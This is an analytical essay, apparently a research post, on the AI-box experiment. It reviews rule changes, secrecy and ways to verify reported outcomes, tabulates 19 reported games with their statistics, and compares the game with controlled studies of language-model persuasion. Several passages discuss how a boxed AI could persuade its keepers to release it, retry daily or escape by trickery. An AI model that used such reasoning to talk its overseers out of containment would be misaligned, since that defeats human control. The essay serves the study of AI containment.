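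The results also cannot show what effect the new rules had. Tuxedage lost under the old rules and then won under his own, but in between he had also spent months thinking about strategy, written a script and found a different opponent who paid him to play. If a new rule raised the AI player's chance of winning from 20% to 30%, organisers would need about 290 games under each version of the rules to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards.

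Each revision was defensible on its own, but so would many others have been, and the people choosing among them had a side. Tuxedage wanted to prove that the AI could win, and his ruleset helped the AI player. The amendment from Alexei, who wanted to keep the AI in, helped the gatekeeper. An AI player who can adjust the rules after each loss and who stops after a win will probably have a win to report eventually. Readers who see only that last game can't tell how much of the result came from persuasion and how much from the adjustments.

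### Fixing the rules before play

Numbering the versions of the rules would make much of this visible. Organisers would publish and date each version before anyone played under it, and players would name the version when they announced the game and the handicap. If they wanted an exception, as Alexei did, they would announce that too. Anyone who found a fault during a game would have to finish under the existing rules and propose a correction for the next version, noting the complaint and which side the change would probably help. The organisers would report results separately for each version.

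The 2002 protocol already recommends announcing the game and the handicap publicly, and Yudkowsky allows people to copy the text only if they leave it unaltered, which keeps the wording stable. But a summary can change the rules. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarized the minimum time as a deadline for the AI player. Players should therefore agree on the full text rather than on someone's memory of it.

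Some rule changes are large enough to create a different experiment instead of a new version. *The Hardcore AI Box Experiment* proposes a much harder task for the AI, and a commenter complained that its author had weakened the AI so much that the game no longer had any bearing on a realistic superintelligence. The author replied that one purpose was to show how much harder the task was than in Yudkowsky's experiment. That purpose is reasonable, but the game should have its own name and its results should be kept separate.

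Numbering the versions of the rules would not fix a bad rule or prove that the players obeyed it. The first few games under any new version would still expose unforeseen faults, so organisers could treat those games as pilots. They would announce in advance how many pilots there would be and that none would count towards the result. After the pilots, they would correct the rules once and keep them unchanged for the games that counted.

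## Secrecy and the checking of reported outcomes

Even if players publish fixed rules before a game, outsiders need a way to check that the players followed them. The 2002 protocol gives outsiders very little to go on, because its outcome-only reporting rule keeps everything but the result secret unless both players agree to publish more. The rule applies whether or not the gatekeeper releases the AI.

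### The case for secrecy

Yudkowsky had two reasons for the rule. People who don't know why a gatekeeper released the AI will find it harder to convince themselves that they would have refused. And players who know that nobody will read the log need not fear embarrassment, whether the gatekeeper fell for a trick or was just stubborn. When a mailing-list subscriber asked to see the logs in July 2002, Yudkowsky added, presumably as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password". A root password gives anyone who has it complete control of a computer.

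He was right to worry about hindsight, because someone skimming a log knows how it ends and hasn't spent four hours in the conversation. The AI player may also have tailored the arguments to one gatekeeper, so a reader who finds them weak learns little about whether arguments tailored to that reader would work. But secrecy works only if everyone keeps it, and one LessWrong user expected that somebody would eventually publish the log of a release anyway. If the gatekeeper in that log gave in to a weak case, readers would find it even easier to believe that they wouldn't give in themselves.

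Privacy also changes how people play. Datawitch, the gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, told Ra, the AI player, many things that Datawitch wouldn't want on LessWrong, and thinks the conversation would have gone differently without privacy. A commenter agreed, and added that with an audience, the AI player would avoid some methods and the gatekeeper would have a strong reason to refuse, to avoid being known as the sucker who gave in. Another LessWrong user offered to play gatekeeper on condition that the log became public, and reported that every AI player had backed out.

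Privacy therefore makes the AI player's task easier. It is also unrealistic, because a laboratory would presumably record everything its gatekeeper and AI wrote to each other.

### What a bare outcome can hide

The secrecy rule keeps readers from second-guessing the gatekeeper, but it also prevents them from checking the game. For this reason, a commenter on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* argued that a reported release is rather weak evidence that one took place. Outsiders can't rule out that Ben, the AI player, bribed Anna, the gatekeeper. A small bribe could be enough, because Anna would only have to say she had let an AI out, and nothing dangerous would actually escape.

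Anna might also want to publicise the danger and accept some damage to her reputation for firmness. She and Ben could agree on this beforehand, or he could suggest it during the session. One LessWrong reader imagined a session consisting only of this suggestion and the gatekeeper's "Okay", and remarked that Yudkowsky had denied any such trickery but would have denied it either way. Readers can suspect dishonesty of this kind even when the gatekeeper reportedly refused. After Tuxedage lost to Leotal, one reader thought that a player was probably lying about the experience because the player cared about warning people that gatekeepers can fail.

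Other explanations require no dishonesty. An argument may succeed only because the experiment is a game, in which case a real AI couldn't use it. The players may also have agreed to change a rule or part of the setting and not thought it worth mentioning.

In Byzantine Laser's forum thread, gambler1650, a self-described scientist, doubted that the experiments had happened at all. gambler1650 argued that one person with two accounts could have posted both sides' statements, and found it hard to believe that no gatekeeper had ever let anything slip. A reader of Timwi's post drew the opposite conclusion from the silence, expecting that a player would eventually have exposed any trickery. The silence is poor evidence for either view, since players would stay silent whether they had nothing to expose or were keeping a promise. Arenamontanus replied that some of the people involved were personal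 acquaintances and very sincere, but admitted that gambler1650 would now have to judge Arenamontanus's credibility too.

How much a reported release should convince a reader depends on how likely they thought a release was beforehand. Let *s* be the reader's prior probability that the AI player obtains a genuine release, and *f* the probability that the players report a release when there was none. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a reported release is genuine is *s* / (*s* + *f*(1 − *s*)). If *f* is 1%, a reader who thought a release 20% likely should be 96% confident in the report. An advocate of boxing who thought it 0.1% likely should be only 9% confident.

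The percentages are invented, but they show that secret results are least convincing to the people Yudkowsky wanted to refute. *Shut up and do the impossible!* quotes one of them, a reader who thought that either somebody had faked the tests or Yudkowsky was an evil genius. If better checks reduced *f* to 0.1%, the advocate's confidence would rise from 9% to 50%.

### The 2024 game

When Datawitch reported releasing Ra's AI in 2024, readers had little evidence beyond Datawitch's own account. The two lived together, and housemates can return favours in many ways that outsiders cannot see. They played in separate rooms, communicating only by text over Discord, a chat service. No money was at stake, so Datawitch lost only pride by releasing the AI. Datawitch had told a few friends about the game and agreed with Ra to write about it afterwards, but the two had not announced it publicly.

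*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* lists the missing stake, the missing announcement and the use of Discord as departures from the rules. Using Discord was harmless, but without an announcement, outsiders can't confirm that Datawitch would have reported a refusal too. Datawitch was already certain that a superintelligent AI could escape, and so might have wanted to publicise the danger. However, Datawitch denied that the account was meant as an argument against boxing, and someone inventing a result for that purpose would have done better to claim they had followed every rule. Datawitch is probably telling the truth, but readers can't verify it.

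Some readers saw no good reason for the secrecy. One pointed out that the players could have waived the rule, so citing it didn't explain why they kept the secret. Datawitch answered that Yudkowsky hadn't wanted to defeat every challenger in turn, but another reader replied that nobody expected Ra and Datawitch to do so.

Datawitch did answer a few questions about the method, saying that Ra had not used a technique described in another post and that the same approach would work on Datawitch again, in less time. Such answers are useful, but the 2002 protocol forbids them unless both players consent, and each one narrows down the method a little. Once a gatekeeper has denied several guesses, declining to deny the next one looks like confirmation that it is correct.

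### Announcements and signatures

Announcing the game and the handicap in advance, as the 2002 protocol recommends, prevents the players from inventing a game afterwards and makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result. If they also post the full rules and the setting, readers can see any change made before the start. An announcement also lets doubters commit to a prediction. One LessWrong reader recalled hearing about Yudkowsky's experiments before he ran them and confidently predicting that nobody would let him out. But an announcement does not prevent bribery, and two people planning a fake release can announce it as easily as a real game.

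A gatekeeper who confirms a release should, if possible, add a digital signature, which is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message and that anyone can check. This stops the AI player from posting a false confession in the gatekeeper's name. But if other people don't know who owns the key, the signature doesn't answer gambler1650's suspicion that one person was using two accounts. SoundLogic played under a pseudonym, and Tuxedage would neither confirm nor deny that he had found out who SoundLogic was.

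A longer signed statement would make lying less comfortable, though no signature can show that the confession is true. The gatekeeper could declare that nobody had paid or threatened them, that the players had changed no rules, and that a wish to warn the public had not influenced their decision. This would reveal little about the AI player's arguments. A gatekeeper who had taken a bribe would have to tell several specific lies, and the statement might remind honest players of a rule change they had forgotten to report.

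In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the gatekeeper who refused to release the AI found the game uninteresting and contributed no summary, so readers have only the AI player's account. This is less worrying than a release reported only by the AI player, because then the AI player would be claiming a win that the gatekeeper hadn't confirmed.

### How independent was the reader in 2013?

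Leotal, the gatekeeper who had beaten Tuxedage earlier that year, read the log of SoundLogic's game. Tuxedage called him "a sorta independent authority". According to Tuxedage, Leotal confirmed that the reported outcome was true and that Tuxedage had neither broken any rules nor used a tactic contrary to the general spirit of the experiment. If Leotal read carefully, this excludes a bribe offered in the chat and a change of rules during the session. It may not exclude an argument that works only in a game, depending on what Leotal thought the spirit of the experiment was.

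Leotal had refused to release Tuxedage's AI, so he had no release of his own to excuse, and six hours as gatekeeper had taught him what the role involved. But Tuxedage chose him, and he had already publicly endorsed Tuxedage's account of their own game. He also stood to gain from confirming the win, because it made Tuxedage look more formidable and his own refusal more impressive. Tuxedage's report gives the verdict in Tuxedage's words and includes no statement from Leotal. There is no sign that Leotal lied, but someone who doubted the win would have chosen a different person to confirm it, so "sorta" is about right.

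The best reader would be a known sceptic whom the doubters nominate, since a sceptic who confirms a release goes against their inclination. The commenter on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* who offered ten-to-one odds wanted a referee whom both sides accepted. Another commenter there proposed that a trusted reader publish only a few bits of information, such as whether each of two theories was true, false or in between: that the AI player had bribed the gatekeeper, and that the gatekeeper wanted to spread the word about AI safety. If the players fixed these questions before the game, the reader would answer the same ones whatever had happened, and nobody could draw conclusions from a refusal to comment.

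Even an independent reader can judge only the text that the players supply. If each player sends a copy separately, the reader can detect an alteration by one of them, but not a script the two wrote together in advance.

### Games with published logs

MileyCyrus, who played the AI, and Dorikka, the gatekeeper, published their conversation in *AI Box Log*. Dorikka kept the AI in the box, but the log includes details that readers couldn't have learned from the outcome alone. MileyCyrus said at the start that winning wasn't the aim, and about half an hour later restarted the story with a different AI. MileyCyrus also told Dorikka that the protocol forbids the AI to give gifts with a hidden means of escape. The protocol actually allows such gifts but doesn't count an escape by that route as a win, so the players had apparently changed a rule by mistake.

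Readers then argued about how much the refusal was worth, which they could do only because they had read the conversation. One thought Dorikka had gone against the spirit of the exercise by refusing to use the AI's answers, because a gatekeeper who won't use them has already admitted that the box isn't safe enough. Another quoted the rule that lets the gatekeeper resist by any means.

Gatekeepers who refuse to release the AI have more reason to publish than AI players who win, because they can boast about refusing, while a winning AI player may want to reuse the method. A LessWrong reader who knew of several published refusals but no published release began to wonder whether the AI had ever really won. Publishing only refusals can therefore make reports of secret releases less believable.

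Khoth, another LessWrong user, published a game that the AI apparently won. Pinkgothic thought that Khoth had followed the letter of the rules but not their spirit, and that the method might work only on the person playing the gatekeeper, not on the character. Another reader found the case for release unconvincing. If only the outcome had been reported, the game would have counted as a release.

The log in which Tarwedge releases pinkgothic's AI is a better test of Yudkowsky's prediction about hindsight. The log is incomplete because Tarwedge's computer restarted during the game, and the players reconstructed part of the conversation from memory. One reader reacted as Yudkowsky had feared, saying they would never have done what Tarwedge did, but still found the log very convincing about what would happen with a real boxed AI. Another had thought it unlikely that a sane person of average intelligence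 would release an AI, and after reading the log thought it very likely. A third still didn't believe the result but accepted that it seemed genuine, which they would not do for games with secret logs.

Three comments are too few to show how most people would react, but they suggest that Yudkowsky underestimated what readers can learn from a log. A reader who believes they would have refused to release the AI can still learn that another gatekeeper released it.

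Pinkgothic's acquaintance pixie reviewed the log before its publication. She found that the players had agreed on a setting in which competent people had built the AI, and worried that this might have made Tarwedge more willing to trust it. She doubted that the setting had decided the game and still counted the result as a win, but she and pinkgothic concluded that the rules should supply a neutral setting. Because the log is public, others can check her judgement, unlike Leotal's.

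### Sealing the log

Pinkgothic and Tarwedge had not meant to publish their log and changed their minds after the game, so they talked without an audience in mind. This is an advantage, but players who decide afterwards can choose to publish only the logs that suit them. Promising publication beforehand prevents this selection, but it may change what players are willing to say.

A sealed log would reduce both problems. Before the game, the players would agree to release the log on a fixed date, perhaps five years later. Right after the session, they would publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. Anyone could repeat the calculation on the released log, and even one altered letter would produce a different code. Readers could then look for bribes in the chat, changed rules and arguments that depended on the game, knowing that nobody had edited the text since the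 day of the session. They still couldn't detect a scripted session or a payment made outside the chat.

The delay would let the AI player reuse the method for a few years and might make publication less embarrassing, but some passages would still be too personal to release. Arenamontanus, who wanted to abandon secrecy altogether, suggested in Byzantine Laser's thread that players could redact sensitive material. If the whole log had a single hash, removing one sentence would make the check fail. Players should therefore calculate a separate hash for each message, after adding random characters to it so that nobody can guess short messages from their hashes. Readers could then verify every remaining message and see how many the players had removed.

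## What the recorded outcomes can and cannot show

None of the games reported so far has a sealed log, and only a few have any log at all, so outsiders must rely mostly on the players' accounts. The table lists 19 games that at least one player reported in enough detail to tell them apart from the others. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Year | Gatekeeper | AI player | Rules | Stake | Public notice before play | Result |
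|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Russell | Yudkowsky | secrecy and two-hour minimum | AI player risks $10 | – | release |
| 2002 | McFadzean | Yudkowsky | secrecy and two-hour minimum | AI player risks $20 | – | release |
| by 2008 | not named | Yudkowsky | apparently 2002 protocol | gatekeeper risks thousands | – | release |
| by 2008 | Wallace | Yudkowsky | 2002 protocol | gatekeeper risks thousands | – | refusal |
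| by 2008 | not named | Yudkowsky | apparently 2002 protocol | gatekeeper risks thousands | – | refusal |
| 2013 | Leotal | Tuxedage | apparently 2002 protocol | – | – | refusal |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | Fjoelsvider | 2002 protocol | – | – | AI player conceded |
| 2013 | SoundLogic | Tuxedage | 2013 ruleset | gatekeeper risks $40 | rules only, a day ahead at most | release |
| 2013 | Alexei | Tuxedage | 2013 ruleset, amended | gatekeeper risks $750 | public challenge | refusal |
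| 2013 | anonymous | Tuxedage | 2013 ruleset | gatekeeper risks $750 | – | refusal |
| 2013 | DEA7TH | Tuxedage | – | – | – | AI player won |
| 2013 | second anonymous | Tuxedage | – | – | – | AI player won |
| by 2014 | not named | Khoth | – | – | – | AI player apparently won |
| 2015 | Tarwedge | pinkgothic | 2013 ruleset | none | – | release |
| about 2015 | a commenter | the commenter's friend | – | – | – | refusal |
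| 2024 | Datawitch | Ra | 2002 protocol, amended | none | none | release |
| – | Dorikka | MileyCyrus | 2002 protocol, partly misremembered | – | – | refusal |
| – | not named (the slow gatekeeper) | not named | – | – | – | refusal |
| – | DaemonicSigil | Double | 2013 ruleset without stakes | none | public invitation | AI player forfeited |

The AI player won nine of these games, and the AI stayed in its box in the other ten. Only six of the nine wins are clearly releases, because Tuxedage recorded two simply as wins and Khoth's may have been a technicality. Yudkowsky or Tuxedage took part in 12 of the 19 games. The AI player won three of the other seven.

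The dates of Yudkowsky's three later games are uncertain. A web page called *AI-box experiment* dates them to about 2004 and 2005, but its source for the end of the series is Yudkowsky's 2008 account, which gives no dates.

### Games missing from the table

The table is certainly incomplete. A collection of links about the experiments includes a post from Tuxedage's blog on a game between Fourfire, as gatekeeper, and Helltank, as the AI player, but the title doesn't give the result. One LessWrong user signed up to play the AI and later reported only that they had lost after putting up a good fight. A commenter on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* said they had once won as gatekeeper but didn't name the opponent or the year. The table leaves out mentions with this little detail because some may refer to games already in it.

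A bigger gap is the missing series of games that Justin Corwin played. In Byzantine Laser's thread, Arenamontanus linked to a July 2002 message about another person who had succeeded as the AI. A reader of Tuxedage's post recalled what was probably the same series, but warned that their memory was "extremely fallible". As the reader remembered it, every gatekeeper released the AI except one, a fundamentalist Christian who refused because she considered the whole field immoral. If Corwin played ten games and won nine, adding this one series to the table would raise the AI players' share of wins from 47% to 62%.

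### Yudkowsky's five games

Gatekeepers released Yudkowsky's AI in three of five games (60%), but very different underlying rates could have produced that result. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to about 95%. At the lower limit, a 14.7% chance of release per game, three or more releases in five games would happen 2.5% of the time. At the upper limit, 94.7%, three or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time.

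Even that calculation is oversimplified, because it assumes five independent games with the same chance of release. Yudkowsky changed the stakes and the kind of opponent after two games, and he presumably learned something from each game.

Yudkowsky also decided when to stop after seeing the results. A player who gives up after a second loss always ends the series on a loss, which on average pulls the share of wins below the true rate. If he had planned from the start to stop at his second loss, the standard unbiased estimate would leave out the final game, because the plan fixed its result, and give three wins in four, or 75%. Nothing suggests that he had such a plan, so 75% isn't a better figure than the 60% from all five games, though people could defend either.

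Both of the convinced advocates of boxing released the AI, while only one of the three paying challengers did. This does not establish that the choice of gatekeeper made the difference, because the split could have arisen by chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the three releases and two refusals had fallen among the five gatekeepers at random.

There are ten ways to choose which two of the five gatekeepers refuse. In three of them, both are paying challengers, as actually happened. In six, one is a challenger and one an advocate, and in the last, both are advocates. The two-sided *p*-value adds the probabilities of all splits that are no more likely than the actual one, which gives 3/10 + 1/10 = 0.4. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven 40% of the time, so the five games can't show that selection mattered.

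The recorded outcomes also can't show that it made no difference whether a gatekeeper was an advocate or a challenger, because groups of two and three are too small for any result to reach the customary significance threshold of 0.05. Even if both advocates had released the AI and all three challengers had refused, the *p*-value would have been 0.1.

The same limit applies to the claim in the wiki article *AI-box experiment* that Yudkowsky beat his followers and lost to outsiders. Even if all three people who released the AI were followers and both who refused were outsiders, the *p*-value would again be 0.1. The article's writers also probably sorted the gatekeepers after learning who had won, which would weaken the evidence further.

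### When players report only some games

Yudkowsky's page with the 2002 protocol still lists only his first two games. He disclosed the later ones, including his losses, in 2008 and said he had never got around to adding them, so the omission looks like neglect rather than concealment. But someone who reads only that page would see two wins in two games, which gives a 95% interval of about 16% to 100% for his win rate, and would not learn that he later lost some games.

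Refusals are probably more likely than releases to go unreported. The commenter who had won as gatekeeper suspected this, because people don't bother to report a win they expected, and gave their own silence as an example.

Selective reporting can inflate the apparent release rate even if every report is true. Suppose that 5% of games end in release, and that players report every release but only one refusal in five. Out of 100 games, they would report all five releases and 19 of the 95 refusals. Releases would then make up 5 of the 24 reported games, or 21%, about four times the true rate.

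The same calculation can be used to work backwards from reported outcomes to possible true release rates. If *r* is the true release rate and players report every release but only a share *q* of refusals, releases make up *r* / (*r* + *q*(1 − *r*)) of the reports. The next table shows which true rates would fit nine wins in 19 reported games, treating all nine as releases.

| Share of refusals that players report | True release rate |
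|---|---|
| all | 47% |
| half | 31% |
| one in five | 15% |
| one in twenty | 4% |

Nobody knows which row is right. In September 2013, Tuxedage wrote that, as far as he knew, only he and Yudkowsky had won as the AI, out of "many many" games. He later added a link to one other victory. But AI players won four and lost four of the games in the main table with known dates up to his win against SoundLogic. If Tuxedage was right about the number of games, most of the missing ones were refusals. However, he evidently didn't know about Corwin's series, so releases can go missing too.

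Some games never take place. One of Tuxedage's readers had offered several times to play gatekeeper without finding an opponent, and thought that willing gatekeepers outnumbered willing AI players. Those who volunteer to play the AI are probably unusually confident or well prepared. If so, even a complete list of games would overstate how often an ordinary person playing the AI could persuade a gatekeeper to let it out.

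### Possible, common or certain

People who cite the games tend to run together three claims:

- A gatekeeper who is trying to refuse can end up releasing the AI after talking to a human.
- Gatekeepers commonly do so.
- A real confined AI would persuade its keepers to release it.

The games are fairly good evidence that release can happen, because one genuine case is enough to show it. Five different AI players have reported wins. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 50% chance, for each player, that none of their wins was genuine. If these doubts were independent, the chance that none of the five had a genuine win would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. The doubts aren't fully independent, because a single explanation, such as gatekeepers wanting to publicise the danger of AI, could cover several games.

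Tarwedge's game is useful here because most of the log is public. Before the game, he gave pinkgothic a 0% chance of winning because he meant to keep the AI in by any means, but he then released it. This is close to the kind of case Yudkowsky wanted in 2002, although Tarwedge thought an AI that only answers questions had a 25% chance of beating him.

Tuxedage seems to have been of two minds about whether release is common. In a single post he repeated his claim that winning as the AI was "ridiculously easy" and told gatekeepers that they should win by default, with any exception "a statistical anomaly". He could consistently have said that winning was rare but easier than most people think, but "ridiculously easy" is a much stronger claim.

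AI-box experiments may have no single release rate. Yudkowsky's losses suggest that he had no method that works on everybody, and Tuxedage also doubted that an easy, universal method exists. The wiki article goes further and argues that Yudkowsky can't have had a correct argument for release, or he would have won every time. That doesn't quite follow, since a stubborn gatekeeper can reject a correct argument. If success depends on how well the AI player suits the gatekeeper, the release rate will change with the players.

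Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left readers to decide whether that is better than no evidence. It is much better than none for the claim that release can happen, because an anecdote can establish that something happened once. Estimating how often release happens requires knowing how many games were played and how the players were chosen, and the anecdotes do not include this information.

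### The game and a real box

The claim that a real AI would be released depends on how the game differs from the real case. The game is easier for the AI because the stakes are fictional, the gatekeeper knows it is a game, and the AI player doesn't have to support arguments with facts. But it is also harder because the AI player is only human, the session is short, and an escape by trickery doesn't count.

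A commenter on Datawitch's account explained why the lack of facts matters. People are usually wise to check a long argument before they believe it, even if they can't fault it, because clever arguments for false conclusions are common. In the game, the AI player may announce that the world's best scientists have checked the reasoning and found no flaw.

Datawitch thought wins by AI players with such "massive handicaps" were at least weak evidence that a superintelligent AI could get out. But some conditions are easier for the AI in the game than in reality, so the argument establishes much less than it seems to. It would be strong if every difference made the game harder, because a more capable AI could presumably do under easier conditions whatever a human can do under harder ones.

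The differences in one direction can't be subtracted from those in the other, because the games don't measure how large each one is, since every AI player was human and no gatekeeper believed that a release would be dangerous. Guesses don't help much. Suppose that gatekeepers release the AI in 20% of games, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that real danger would divide those odds by between 2 and 100, while a real AI's ability and extra time would multiply them by between 2 and 1,000. The chance of release could then be anywhere from 0.5% to more than 99%.

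The differences also depend on one another, and some of them could work in either direction:

| Feature of the game | Why a real release might be less likely | Why a real release might be more likely |
|---|---|---|
| The stakes are fictional | The gatekeeper fears a real catastrophe | The AI can offer real benefits |
| Arguments need no facts | The keepers can test what the AI says | The AI may pass the tests |
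| The AI player is human | Intelligence may not overcome stubbornness | The AI may be far more persuasive |
| The session is short | The keepers can rest and take advice | The AI can try again every day |
| Trickery doesn't count | – | The AI may escape without anyone deciding to free it |
| Release ends the game | The AI may still be inside a larger box | – |

The need to back claims with facts would severely handicap a human playing the AI, who has no cure for cancer to offer. A real AI that had one would lose nothing by submitting it to a test, and its keepers would have much better grounds for listening than any gatekeeper in a game. How much this difference matters therefore depends on how capable the AI is, so nobody can assign it a fixed size and subtract it from the AI's advantages.

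Greater intelligence may not always make persuasion easier. One of Tuxedage's readers suggested trying to get a two-year-old who hates you to eat vegetables, and another said the child can resist a far superior intelligence "through sheer pigheadedness". But a toddler resists partly by not understanding the argument. The keepers of a real AI would have to understand what it wrote to use its answers or judge whether it was safe.

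Small chances of release add up over many conversations, just as they do over many arguments in one session. If the chance were 1% per conversation, the chance of at least one release in 100 independent conversations would be 63%, so release could be unlikely in any one session and still likely over a year. The 63% figure would be lower if gatekeepers shared their experiences and became harder to persuade.

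The last row of the table comes from another commenter on Datawitch's account, who compared AI safety with fire safety. Builders put electrical junctions in boxes, divide large buildings into compartments and leave gaps between buildings because they expect some fires to get past the first barrier. Similarly, an AI that talked its way out of a sealed computer might still be inside a guarded network. The commenter admitted that an escaped AI, unlike a fire, gives off no smoke, so people would need to keep checking which software their computers were running.

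All of this assumes that an AI's makers want to keep it in. Datawitch pointed out in 2024 that OpenAI and Google had given their AIs internet access within months of launching them. No AI had to persuade a reluctant gatekeeper, and one commenter thought the reason was obvious, since companies have to pay for their research somehow. Another replied that the companies had screened their models first, partly by having people read what a model wrote and decide whether to approve the model. This second commenter suspected that many of those reviewers overestimate their resistance to persuasion, as many gatekeepers had. But approving models is a normal part of the reviewers' job, so to win their approval, a model wouldn't have to talk them out of a firm decision to refuse, as it would with a gatekeeper.

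## What controlled persuasion experiments offer a stricter protocol

Nobody can work out a release rate from 19 games that the players arranged and reported themselves. Researchers have run much larger experiments on how far language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can change people's answers, opinions and choices through text. None of their participants guarded a box, but the researchers solved several problems that AI-box players have left open.

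### A quiz with a paid persuader

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) published their study plan in advance and recruited 1,242 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They randomly assigned 888 people to take a ten-question quiz and 354 to act as persuaders. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

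Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time. These figures overstate the effect of persuasion, because people would sometimes have given those answers anyway. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers were wrong 45% of the time, compared with 30% for people who took the quiz alone. Claude's arguments therefore account for about 15 percentage points, or a third of the errors.

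None of the recorded AI-box games had a comparison group like this. Some gatekeepers might release an AI out of boredom, curiosity or mischief, even if it had spent the two hours discussing gardening. A report of the outcome alone would make this look like persuasion.

Quiz takers also varied in how often they followed Claude, from only 10% of the questions to all of them. With differences that large, a single game is very weak evidence of how the next gatekeeper will behave.

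### Models against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk to a human persuader, a language model that tried to persuade them, or a model that chatted about a neutral topic.

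The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A model raised the average donation by 21 pence over the neutral chat, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

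The models' advantage seems to come mainly from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The models' lead disappeared when the researchers made them write at roughly human length and speed, though the debaters had also had extra coaching by then.

A language model playing the boxed AI would write about 16,000 words in two hours if it sent six or seven 294-word messages every 14 minutes. That is three times as much as a person playing the AI would write at the typing speeds recorded in 2013. Organisers should limit the model's speed and message length if they want results comparable with the older games, and leave both unrestricted if they want to know what a real AI could do.

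The experiments also show that software can enforce some of the rules that AI-box players have argued about. Hackenburg and colleagues' platform made the two sides take turns, disabled copying and pasting, and ended the conversation if either side was inactive for four minutes. The time limit would stop an AI player from keeping the gatekeeper waiting longer than that for a reply. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a platform that required at least 50 words in each participant's opening message.

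### Length and repetition

These experiments provide little evidence about whether a longer conversation persuades more people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared conversations averaging seven turns and nine minutes with a single 200-word message. The conversations were 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% more persuasive with another. This suggests that Yudkowsky's one-sentence version of the game would be much harder for the AI player than the usual one. However, the conversations also contained more text, so the back-and-forth may not have caused the whole difference.

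Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked participants for their opinion after every message from a model. In one analysis, 44 people barely changed their opinions, while 40 shifted by an average of about 44% of the scale. Those 40 shifted most at the beginning, then moved partway back. If gatekeepers behaved like this, releases would come early, but all three timed releases in the AI-box record came after more than two hours. Short chats about opinions are therefore probably a poor guide to long games about a firm decision.

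Among language models, longer exchanges seem to help the persuader. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports a pilot in which one model changed another's position more often as the limit rose from 8 turns to 64, although the gains levelled off toward the top of that range. The pilot used a single pair of models, and models, unlike people, don't get tired or have other commitments. To measure the effect on people, researchers would have to assign some gatekeepers to one hour and others to four. The human experiments described here either fixed the number of turns or let participants stop when they liked, and people who stay longer may simply be more interested.

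The quiz provides better evidence on repetition. On the first question, Claude was about 13 points more successful than the human persuaders, but its success fell by roughly one point with each further question, while theirs stayed level. By the tenth question, its lead had shrunk to about four points. The decline was significant only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also looked at quiz takers who remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Their overall compliance was 72.6% before this happened and 60.5% afterwards.

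The AI player may lie in an AI-box game, and these results suggest that a lie the gatekeeper detects could weaken every later argument. They also give some reason to doubt that each argument or daily conversation has the same chance of leading to release. But the quiz covered ten unrelated questions, while an AI player can spend the whole session on one decision and return to whatever seemed to work. Liu and colleagues also did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

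In *Talk2AI*, 814 people completed four weekly conversations of ten turns each. A similar AI-box study could show whether gatekeepers become harder or easier to persuade from one shift to the next.

Persuasion also fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This doesn't help if the gatekeeper opens the box during the conversation, but it supports requiring them to confirm the decision later. The best delay is unclear because neither study measured opinions the next day.

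### Changing an opinion and breaking a resolution

| | AI-box games | Liu and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | no | yes | yes |
| Comparison group | none | people who took the quiz alone | people who had a neutral chat |
| Money at stake for the person being persuaded | nothing to thousands of dollars | pay for correct answers | £1 in the donation experiment |
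| Typical conversation | two hours or more | about two turns per question | six turns in 14 minutes |
| Has the person resolved to refuse? | usually | no | no |

The last row describes the main weakness of these experiments as evidence about boxing. A quiz taker who is unsure of an answer should listen to advice, especially when a correct answer earns money, whereas a gatekeeper has already announced a decision and usually loses money or face by abandoning it.

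The closest result concerns people who initially opposed the policy they discussed. After talking to a model, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders. That is a real change of mind, but they hadn't promised to remain opposed, and changing a rating had no consequences for them.

Other researchers have measured a single act instead of an opinion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 400 people in each of five conditions chose one of five books. The share who picked a sponsored book ranged from 22.4% to 61.1%, compared with 20% expected from random choice. Choosing a sponsored book, like releasing the AI, is a yes-or-no outcome. However, these participants had no particular reason to avoid the sponsored books, so 61.1% is not an estimate of how often a determined gatekeeper would give in.

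The experiments are still far easier to check than AI-box games. Hackenburg and colleagues published enough data to reproduce their results, along with 24 example conversations. They withheld the other transcripts because many contained personal details and because people could use them to train more persuasive models. AI-box organisers could similarly publish each gatekeeper's assigned rules, stake, outcome and session length while keeping most logs private. This would preserve much of the secrecy Yudkowsky wanted and still let outsiders repeat the calculations.

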